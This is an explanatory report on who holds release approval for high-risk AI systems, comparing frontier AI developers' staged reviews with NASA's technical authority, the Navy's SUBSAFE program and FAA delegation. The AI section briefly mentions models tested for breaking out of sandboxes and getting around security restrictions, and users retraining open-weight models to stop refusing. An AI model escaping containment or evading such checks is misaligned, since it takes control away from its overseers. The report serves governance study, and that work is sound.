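# Approval and sign-off structures for releasing high-risk AI systems

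## What a release sign-off is and who can hold it

A release sign-off is a recorded decision, by a named person or body, that a system may pass to its next stage of use. Spacecraft need one before launch, as do batches of medicine before they leave the factory. The managers who must deliver such products on budget and on schedule, known as program management, have an incentive to want approval. Many organizations therefore give part of the decision to someone else, often a technical authority, which is a person or office outside program management that owns the technical requirements and decides whether a design meets them. NASA and the US Navy's submarine force both use this arrangement.

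Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now decide whether to release their models, some of which could do serious harm. Whether they could borrow the older arrangements is hard to discuss because "approval" can mean several powers, which different people can hold.

### Six powers

Suppose a developer requires its safeguards to block 99 of every 100 test requests for help making a biological weapon, and a model due for release blocks 97. The person who ran the test and recorded the result had the power to produce the evidence. Someone else set the requirement by choosing the figure of 99. Releasing this model at 97 takes a waiver, which is written permission to depart from a requirement in a particular case. Going ahead while knowing what the model might still help someone do is risk acceptance. An auditor may check whether the team ran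 the prescribed test on the version that will ship. Some person or office can also stop the release, but the power to stop a release does not imply the power to authorize one. A test engineer, for example, may be able to stop a release without having any say in authorizing it.

Waivers and risk acceptance both let a doubtful product go forward, but a waiver concerns only one requirement. A product that meets every requirement still carries some residual risk, which is what remains after all safeguards are in place, so somebody has to accept that risk even when there is nothing to waive. Since March 2007, the US Department of Defense has required this acceptance before any people or equipment are exposed to the hazard, according to a briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA).

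The department also specified who can accept each level of risk. Under a 2013 interim instruction on safety and health hazards, which a U.S. Air Force (2014) briefing reproduces, a program manager could accept medium and low risks. Serious risks went to the program executive officer level, and high risks to the acquisition executive of the military service or agency. The risk level comes from a matrix of severity and probability. In the matrix that NDIA reproduces, a catastrophic accident is a serious risk if its probability is "remote", but a medium risk if its probability is "improbable", so the program manager can accept it alone. Whoever estimates the probability can therefore determine who accepts the risk.

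Waivers can go through a different approval process. NASA's *NPR 8715.3E*, a set of agency safety rules, defines the "approving authority" for a requirement as the person or organization that oversees it and may grant relief from it. NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance holds this authority for the agency's mission assurance requirements. The chief delegates much of it to a technical authority on each program but retains it for some subjects, including orbital debris.

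The table sets two invented organizations side by side.

| Power | All with the program manager | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the evidence | The program's engineers test and report to the manager | The program's engineers test; a second team repeats the critical tests |
| Setting the requirement | Program manager | Technical authority |
| Granting a waiver | Program manager | Technical authority |
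| Accepting residual risk | Program manager | An executive above the program, with the consent of those exposed to the risk |
| Auditing the work | Quality staff who report to the program manager | A quality office that reports to the head of the organization |
| Stopping the release | Program manager | Program manager, technical authority or executive, each acting alone |

Leaving every release decision to the program manager is fast and makes one person accountable for the result, but it also means that disagreements never have to leave the program. A manager who is behind schedule can decide whether 97 is close enough to a required 99 without anyone outside the program knowing the question came up. If the organization divides these powers, the manager still runs the work and can stop a release, but cannot lower the requirement alone.

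### Advice, vetoes and appeals

A person can have a formal role in a release decision but little influence on the outcome. That influence depends largely on what happens after the person says no.

When a person or group has only an advisory role in a release, the decision-makers don't have to follow their advice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives this role to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. An adviser may still have great influence, but it comes from reputation and from the awkwardness of ignoring a written warning.

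The US military gave a veto to the "user representative", who speaks for the people who will operate and maintain a system. A U.S. Air Force (2015) briefing explains that users can block the acceptance of a high or serious risk they find unacceptable, because they, not the officials buying the system, will be exposed to it. The veto covers only hazards that come with the system, and operational commanders may accept operational risks without asking acquisition officials.

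Many vetoes can be overridden by a superior. The strength of such a veto depends on who can override it and what they must do to override it. The veto is a considerable obstacle if only the head of the organization can override it, and only by giving written reasons that the board will read, but it amounts to advice if the program manager can override it.

An appealable decision stands unless somebody contests it, in which case a higher level has to rule. People usually appeal through formal dissent, a recorded disagreement that someone higher up must answer. Unlike a veto, an appeal lets an engineer with no blocking power challenge an approval. But the appeal may be useless if the release goes ahead before the ruling, because some releases, like a rocket launch, can't be undone.

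### Independent of whom, and for what

Organizations often describe their checkers as independent, but the word is almost as ambiguous as "approval". *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies report by a committee that studied the Space Shuttle's software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. For release decisions, it helps to divide independence slightly further, into independence of person, of evidence, of reporting line, and of budget and career.

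Independence of person means that the checker did not build the system. The committee also wanted checkers to form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers. It wanted them to have their own tests and tools, which is independence of evidence. If both teams share a tool, both can miss the same error, so the committee recommended extra checks on any shared tool. Independence of person and independence of evidence are both part of what the committee called technical independence.

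An independent checker reports to an organization outside the program and chooses what to examine, how and when to examine it, and which problems to pursue. The National Academies committee thought such a team most effective when it presents its findings to the developers and to management at the same time. Neither group can then soften the findings before the other sees them. Budget independence means that the program cannot cut off the checker's funding. Career independence also matters, though the committee did not list it separately, because a manager who decides a checker's next promotion has influence over the checker even if the organization chart does not show it.

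An office can be independent in some ways but not others. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had an independent reporting line, since it reported to the center's director and not to the Shuttle program, but it relied on the Shuttle Program Office for part of the money for its safety and quality work.

The committee also graded whole arrangements by their independence. At the strong end, the Navy had one of its laboratories write software for the Trident submarine program and a separate laboratory check it. At the weak end, which the committee called "embedded", the checkers work for the development contractor and report to the same level of management as the developers. A team inside the same company that reports to different managers is "internal". It has some independence, limited by the company's interest in profit, but tends to miss what the developers miss because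 they share a corporate culture. On this scale, an AI developer's in-house safety team can be internal at best, however senior its head is.

More separation is not always better, however, because even an independent warning is of little use if it arrives after the release. Air Force officials told the committee that the farther a checking team is from the daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the developers.

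### The stages of an AI release

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A model passes through several stages of use, rather than a single launch like a spacecraft, and the public sees only the last stage.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path to release into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests a model in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what the model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organizations outside the company can use it. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review, so a model that reaches the public needs at least two sign-offs. OpenAI would also like an earlier one, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should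 have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The reviewers look at a model's capabilities and safeguards. Capability tests measure what the model could do by itself or help someone do, for example whether it could help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, such tests show whether a model may have reached a new tier of risk. The company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better tools and prompting may later improve its performance. Safeguards include training the model to behave as its developer intends, restricting its access, filtering dangerous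 requests and monitoring what it does.

The evidence a reviewer needs changes from stage to stage. In research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment. It cuts the training systems off from the internet and has its strongest models try to break out. Internal deployment removes much of that containment. The model can now reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages and OpenAI's source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the scheme. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. It also installs filters against misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more evaluations and automated attacks on the safeguards, and outside parties test the most capable models. OpenAI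 publishes the results in a "system card".

A model's capability can also mean the decision has to be made earlier. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reached the "High" threshold needed sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reached "Critical" needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to deploy it.

Outsiders can see little of how companies move AI systems into internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organization Apollo Research, described governance of that step as apparently absent. OpenAI's reviews came later, but the company runs them itself. Users and critics notice faults after a public release, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals. The paper contrasts this with medicines, where companies must send trial protocols and results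 to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

A developer can deploy a model externally in two ways. It can host the model, keeping the weights on computers it controls while customers send in requests, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a host can update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the whole system down. Such a shutdown happened on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic said that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that complying meant disabling both models for every customer.

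Nobody can enforce an order to withdraw a model once its weights are published. Download sites can remove the model, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds no way to roll back the copies that people already have. Users can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests, and according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. A sign-off for a hosted model is partly provisional because the developer can reverse the decision, though it cannot undo harm that has already happened. Once weights are uploaded, the developer can no longer stop the release, so whoever accepts the residual risk also accepts it for every later version that strangers may make.

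### Two senses of "high-risk"

People call an AI system "high-risk" for two unrelated reasons, and a system can qualify on one count and not on the other.

The first is capability, since frontier models are high-risk because of what they might do or enable, whatever their developers built them for. OpenAI sets the threshold for its own framework at severe harm, which includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. California's law on the subject uses the term "frontier models". The EU's AI Act uses the term general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and treats the amount of computation used in training as a marker. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3 key definitions provider deployer guide* gives the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

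The AI Act uses "high-risk" differently, defining it by intended use. Under Article 6, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, one route into the category covers AI intended as a safety component of a product, and the other covers uses in sensitive areas. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control among these areas and gives December 2027 as the date their rules start to apply. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk in law. A frontier model's capabilities alone do not make it high-risk, although someone may build a high-risk system on top of it. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the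 AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

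## Technical authority outside program management: NASA and US Navy submarines

NASA moved control of technical requirements out of program management after losing two Space Shuttles and the fourteen people aboard them. Challenger broke apart just after launch on January 28, 1986, and Columbia broke apart during reentry on February 1, 2003. Before each accident, managers had come to treat a known defect as an acceptable risk. The US Navy had divided authority over its submarines after losing Thresher in 1963.

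### The Challenger teleconference

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. On earlier flights, hot gas had leaked past some of the rings and eroded them. Since December 1982 NASA had classed the seal as "Criticality 1", meaning a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the Shuttle. After one flight in 1985 showed erosion of a backup ring, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row, according to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. The Shuttle program officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

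On the afternoon of January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would be too slow to seal the joint. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, told colleagues in Utah to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. He wanted the choice of launch temperature to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

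The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that the worst leak past a ring had come on the coldest flight so far, when the rings were at 53°F. Lund then presented the company's recommendation not to launch if the rings were colder than that.

The engineers' data had a weakness, because a booster had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a criterion. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Joseph Kilminster, who managed the booster program at Thiokol, declined to recommend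 a launch against his engineers' advice.

Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with sketches and photographs until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers. They reasoned that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's Shuttle projects, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

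Lund explained to the commission that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready, but this time, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove that the joint would fail.

Managers at Marshall did not pass the objection on to higher levels of NASA. A serious problem with the boosters should have gone from Mulloy to Reinartz, then to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle program from Houston, and finally to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. Reinartz's deputy suggested alerting Aldrich early in the evening, but Reinartz decided against it. Late that night he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later testified that his level had resolved the issue, since the launch broke no written criterion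 and needed no waiver. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of Kennedy all told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticized Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them to superiors. But the House Committee on Science and Technology, after its own inquiry, considered the underlying problem to be poor technical judgment over several years by people who had seen the joint getting worse and had not fixed it.

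The two diagnoses imply different remedies. A way to bypass the booster managers would have helped if the problem was that Aldrich and Moore never heard the warning, but it would have helped less if they had heard it and agreed with Mulloy. Hardy's part in the call gives the House committee's view some support, because he was a senior engineer outside the projects office and read the data much as Mulloy did. An independent office needs enough expertise and information to reach a different answer when the program is wrong.

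### What the Columbia investigators recommended

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and the program had grown used to it. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but Shuttle managers did not pursue the requests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identifies the same reversal that Lund had described. Engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous before managers would look for it, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

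The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a much stronger safety organization than the one the Rogers Commission had criticized. Instead, it found Shuttle managers and engineers who were overconfident and who deferred to cumbersome regulations over the fundamentals of safety. The program also controlled the money for much of the engineering and safety work that was supposed to check it. Warwick's article for FlightGlobal quotes the objection of Stephen Turcotte, a Navy admiral on the board, that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

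The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and every waiver to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would independently verify launch readiness and decide which events counted as anomalies.

A manager who decides what counts as an anomaly can keep a problem from reviewers without hiding any data. Before the Challenger accident, NASA required its Shuttle projects to log every flight anomaly and send it to Aldrich's office for formal closure. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never entered the log. Aldrich told the Rogers Commission that anomaly reporting was one of several ways he could have been warned.

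NASA first responded to the Columbia board's recommendation by creating an Independent Technical Authority in the chief engineer's office. According to a status report carried by SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed the agency's preparations to fly again thought this met the intent of the recommendation because it took technical requirements out of the Shuttle managers' direct control. NASA later spread the authority across its centers and disciplines, and its *Technical Authority FAQs* describe this wider system as the way the agency carries out the recommendation.

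### NASA's three technical authorities

NASA (2020) describes the system in its governance handbook. NASA issued this edition in January 2020 and last amended it in December 2023. Its printed expiry date is January 2025, so some details may have changed since.

Under the handbook, NASA has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Their authority comes from the Administrator, who heads the agency. For engineering and safety, it passes through the associate administrator to the chief engineer and the chief of safety and mission assurance, and from them to the directors of NASA's centers. The chief health and medical officer holds the health authority. Officials at each center then receive delegated authority over particular projects. Their funding does not come through the programs they oversee.

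The program manager remains responsible for the safety and success of the program. The technical authorities independently assess its risks, rule on waivers to the requirements they own, and help run the dissent process, but they do not run the program or supervise its manager. Both lines of authority end with the Administrator, who answers to Congress for accidents and delays.

Suppose an engineering standard requires a valve on a crewed capsule to work at 20 degrees above the highest temperature expected in flight. The valve has passed its test at only 12 degrees above, and a redesign would delay the launch by three months. The project manager thinks 12 degrees is enough and asks for a waiver.

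The request goes to the organization that set the requirement, in this case the engineering technical authority, unless NASA has formally delegated the decision elsewhere. Management one level higher must be told about the request in good time, and can agree with the decision or overrule it. Under this rule, Mulloy would have found it much harder to keep his waivers at his own level.

Suppose the engineering authority refuses the request because the test covered only one valve. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, written for an earlier edition of the project management rules, the manager can then accept the ruling, withdraw the request, or take the dispute to a higher level through the dissent process. The technical authorities have to settle any differences among themselves before they rule, so the manager cannot pick the most convenient answer.

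Suppose the manager tests four more valves, all four pass at 12 degrees, and the engineering authority grants the waiver. The capsule still needs a separate risk acceptance before it can fly. The relevant technical authorities must formally agree that the risk is acceptable. Since a failure could hurt the crew, the astronauts (or their official representative) and their supervisors must also consent to the risk. The program manager then formally accepts the risk, and the approved waiver goes into the project's records.

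The manager therefore signs last and needs others' agreement, whereas the older Defense Department scheme let a manager accept a medium risk alone. But the NASA manager still writes the case for the waiver, and usually knows more about the hardware than the people deciding on the request.

The agency also wants its managers to use this route. The handbook promotes "Risk Leadership", a philosophy aimed at faster decisions, and treats adjusting requirements to suit a project as normal and expected. This is sensible because NASA flies cheap experiments as well as astronauts, and a rule written for one may be pointless for the other. It also means a technical authority may spend much of its time agreeing to exceptions.

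### How a formal dissent works

An engineer who disagrees with a NASA decision has three choices under the handbook. The engineer can come round to the decision, support it while still disagreeing, or raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent proceeds as follows:

1. The dissenter asks NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it through the formal process.
2. Both sides establish which facts they agree on, and set out their positions, reasons and recommendations.
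3. They present the dispute together to the next level of management, in whichever lines of authority it involves.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome, or with how managers handled the dispute, can appeal to the next level, and eventually to the Administrator.

Anyone who rejects a dissent while an appeal is pending must explain why to the dissenter and to higher-level managers. A center director can ask for a faster hearing. The technical authorities are responsible for guiding the process, as Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) told engineers at a NASA seminar, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*.

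These rules might not have stopped the Challenger launch. Boisjoly worked for a contractor, and the handbook covers contractors only as far as their contracts provide. He would also have had to ask for a formal dissent, and he told the commission that after the caucus he saw no point in doing more. Boisjoly had the "clear and sound rationale" that NASA requires for a dissent, but Mulloy could have replied that nobody had quantified it.

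Time would also have been short, because the call ended little more than ten hours before the scheduled launch and none of the steps above suspends a decision during an appeal. The process would have helped most if somebody at Marshall had started it, because a recorded dispute between Marshall and Thiokol would have had to go up to the next level. Reinartz could not have decided by himself that Aldrich didn't need to know.

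### SUBSAFE and the Navy's division of authority

NASA and the Navy had discussed how each assured safety before the Columbia accident, according to NASA's plan for returning the Shuttle to flight (NASA, 2004). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also cited the Navy's submarine program as a model, observing that the submarine force rarely waived its safety requirements, while NASA waived its own more easily.

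USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a seawater pipe had probably failed in the engine room. Flooding then led to a loss of power, and the crew could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to bring the submarine up. They also found weak specifications and missing records of work on critical parts. Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program meant to keep water out of its submarines and let a crew recover if any gets in.

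Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, describes the Navy's submarine safety program in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The program manager for a class of submarine is responsible for cost, schedule and overall success. An independent technical authority sets the technical requirements and decides which solutions are acceptable. A separate safety and quality organization checks compliance, partly through audits. These groups argue with one another, and Leveson considers that tension healthy.

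Under this division, the manager may choose only among options that the technical authority has already found acceptable. For example, if an inspector finds corrosion in a seawater pipe, the technical authority might accept either a new section of pipe or a welded repair with extra inspection. The manager can pick the weld because it is cheaper, but cannot leave the pipe alone until the next overhaul unless the technical authority adds that option, perhaps with a limit on how deep the submarine may dive.

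At NASA, the manager proposes a departure from a requirement and asks others to agree. In the Navy, technical staff first decide which options are acceptable, and cost and schedule are considered afterwards. This difference is limited, because the Navy also approves departures from its specifications and managers can press for more options. Still, an authority that lists the acceptable options does not have to start from the one the program prefers.

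SUBSAFE also bases certification only on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts about a part that come from observation, measurement or testing and that someone else can verify. An engineer's confidence does not count, and neither does a calculated probability of failure. If a shipyard cannot produce the record for a critical weld, the Navy treats the weld as uncertified even if it is probably sound. The program has to show that the submarine is safe, whereas in January 1986 Thiokol's engineers were expected to show that launching Challenger was unsafe.

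SUBSAFE can be this strict partly because it is narrow. It covers the hull, the systems exposed to seawater and the equipment needed to recover from flooding. It does not certify that the weapons work or that the crew can navigate. Engineers had also long understood how pipes and hulls fail under pressure, so the Navy could write standards for acceptable parts.

### What the loss record can prove

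In October 2003, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee that the Navy had lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After SUBSAFE began, he said, it lost only one, Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. In 2011, Leveson reported that the Navy had still never lost a certified submarine.

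Sullivan gave two reasons for not counting Scorpion against the program. The submarine was not SUBSAFE-certified, because the Navy had put off some of the necessary work, and the evidence suggested a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. Experts still disagree about what sank it, so the second reason is weaker than the first.

Leaving Scorpion out of the safety program's statistics makes sense for judging whether certified submarines sink, but less sense for judging whether the Navy's whole system kept its crews safe, because the Navy chose to send an uncertified submarine to sea. A safety program has a gap if managers can postpone it, even if its statistics exclude the loss.

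Judging by the headline figures, luck alone cannot explain the improvement. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the 40 years up to Sullivan's testimony. If losses had occurred at random at that steady rate, the chance of losing none would have been well under one in 100,000.

But the earlier period includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines: Cochino after a fire and battery explosions, Stickleback after a collision, and Thresher. Only the loss of Thresher was the kind SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, we would expect about two in the next 40. The chance of seeing none would be roughly one in nine (e^−2.2 ≈ 0.11), so the record under SUBSAFE is encouraging but hardly conclusive.

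The record also doesn't show how much the technical authority contributed on its own, because SUBSAFE combined divided authority with strict records, audits, training and better ballast systems, while submarine design was improving anyway. The count also leaves out some kinds of loss. The Navy scrapped the submarine Miami after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012, which SUBSAFE, a program about flooding at sea, was not designed to prevent.

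A single accident in 2005 gives more direct evidence about part of the program. The submarine San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed, and one sailor died. The hull that protected the crew held, and the crew blew the ballast tanks and reached the surface. SUBSAFE exists to keep that hull intact and to ensure that a submarine can surface. But the accident is better evidence for the program's engineering than for its organizational structure.

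### How a technical authority can weaken

Leveson's work on NASA suggests why an arrangement like the Navy's may not last when another organization copies it. In *Risk Analysis of NASA Independent Technical Authority* (2005), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues examined the agency's first design for this authority after the Columbia accident. They listed what each official had to control and how that control could fail, as an engineer would for the parts of a machine. They then built a computer model of how safety, workload, budgets and the authority's credibility affect one another, and ran it many times with different starting conditions.

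The runs tended to go one of two ways. In some, the authority attracted good engineers and gained influence, which helped it attract more good engineers. In others, it lost credibility, problems piled up and managers paid it less attention. Even when the authority succeeded, people began to think of safety as a solved problem after several safe years and moved attention and resources to other things.

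The number of outstanding waivers was a poor early warning in the model because it rose sharply only when risk was already climbing. The model is a simulation, and many of the relationships in it are estimates, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a real authority is to fail. It does give a plausible account of how an authority could keep its formal powers while losing its influence.

### The Starliner test flight

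The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested NASA's system. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that one company could fly if the other was grounded. Starliner launched on June 5, 2024, with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. Five thrusters failed on the approach to the station, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. It docked after four of the thrusters recovered. NASA eventually sent the capsule home without its crew, who returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

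NASA released an investigation on February 19, 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency had let its wish for two working providers influence engineering and operational decisions. The Columbia board had designed its remedy to prevent that kind of influence.

Testing before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might overheat beyond their qualified limits, and thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigators judged that this misrepresented how serious the problem was. Schedule pressure was also almost constant, with the program within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight.

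If NASA followed its own handbook, the technical authorities agreed to that risk. They may not have known enough to refuse. NASA had bought Starliner under a fixed-price contract and taken a hands-off approach to its development, which the investigators named as a root cause. Isaacman said this left the agency without the knowledge it needed to certify the capsule with confidence (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*, 2026). An engineer whose funding and promotions don't depend on the program may still depend on the contractor for data.

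Dissent was handled badly when NASA had to decide whether the crew could return in the orbiting capsule. The investigators drew on 66 interviews with staff ranging from senior managers to line engineers. Some interviewees thought strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program were lobbying for a crewed return. One said opposing them felt like "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. Staff outside Boeing and the program felt particularly shut out of the data and discussions, according to Scientific American. Some people also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show it was safe.

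Roberto (2026), who co-wrote a study of the Columbia disaster, thought that many of the same problems had returned. Technical staff could raise doubts both at Thiokol in 1986 and in the Starliner meetings, but an unanswered doubt was not enough to hold up the decision.

People were also unsure who was in charge. NASA did not declare a mishap during the flight, although doing so would have given its safety office more responsibility for the investigation. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* quotes Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, as saying that "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear" for far too long. It is hard to appeal a decision to the next level when nobody is sure who made it.

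NASA made the cautious choice in the end, and it may have saved two lives. Another thruster failed while the empty capsule was returning to Earth, leaving only one working thruster to control movement about that axis. The investigators concluded that losing it would have killed a crew. Judged by the result alone, the system could be said to have worked, and the safety panel at first commended the agency's handling of the mission in its report on 2024, according to Tribou in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. The later investigation is stronger evidence about dissent because the investigators asked the people who had been in the meetings.

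Technical authority may still be useful. The people who doubted Starliner prevailed on the question that mattered most, and nobody outside the agency can know what would have happened without independent engineers. But dissent was not easy even with a formal right to it, and the rules on risk acceptance did not stop NASA from launching with a thruster problem it had seen before.

In its next annual report, released in February 2026, the safety panel said a technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards across programs, enough resources, and leaders who keep supporting it. The panel feared that staff losses and uncertain budgets were weakening NASA's oversight of its commercial partners, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

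By June 2026 the Commercial Crew Program had changed its governance model to clarify who is responsible for what during a mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). It had also set up a team to review whether the propulsion system was properly qualified. NASA and Boeing were still working on the overheating thrusters, and Starliner's next flight, which will be uncrewed, had no firm date.

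## Approvers who work for the company they check

NASA knew too little about Starliner partly because Boeing had designed it. An engineer who works for the manufacturer knows the design better, but has a manager who decides on raises and promotions. Some industries put an approver inside the company anyway, and give that person legal authority that the employer is not supposed to override. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets airplane makers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Licensed engineers in the United States put a personal seal on plans for buildings and bridges. In the European Union, a "Qualified Person" must certify every batch of medicine before it goes on sale.

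### Delegated approval at the FAA

A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner in the United States until the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer has to show through analysis and tests that the design meets federal safety standards, and the FAA has to find that it does. Under delegated approval, employees of the manufacturer make many of those findings for the FAA. For example, one Boeing engineer might calculate the loads on a wing bracket, and a colleague with delegated authority would check the calculation against the regulation and sign for the FAA.

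The FAA used to appoint individual approvers itself. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorizes a company instead of individuals. The company sets up a unit to do the FAA's work, and an experienced company could choose the unit's members with little FAA involvement. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

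A company employee who does the FAA's work must act independently of the company. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* explains that the company must give these employees enough authority and keep their other duties from interfering with this work. Congress ordered the review after the 737 MAX accidents, and the panel finished it in 2024.

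The FAA decides whether to issue the type certificate and remains responsible for finding that the design is safe. It is also supposed to make the findings on new or safety-critical features itself and delegate the routine ones. But the division of work can change during a project. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the airplane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

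The FAA can remove people who do this work badly, but it rarely does. In one case under the older system, an appointee stayed in the role for more than three years after the agency first had concerns.

### The engineer's seal

State boards license professional engineers in the United States. A candidate typically needs an accredited degree, about four years of experience and passing scores on two exams. Many plans that affect public safety, such as those for a large building's structure, need a licensed engineer's seal before local officials will accept them.

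An engineer's seal on a plan means that the engineer had "responsible charge" of the work, which the model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying defines as "direct control and personal supervision". An engineer therefore may not seal drawings prepared without their supervision. An employer can fire an engineer who refuses to seal a plan, but must then find another engineer willing to risk their license by sealing it. If someone overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life, the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics requires the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

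In July 1981, two suspended walkways fell in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same steel rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one on separate rods, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, had put his seal on the drawings, but neither he nor his project engineer, Daniel Duncan, had checked whether the connections could carry the load. Both men argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but Missouri's licensing board revoked their licenses, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

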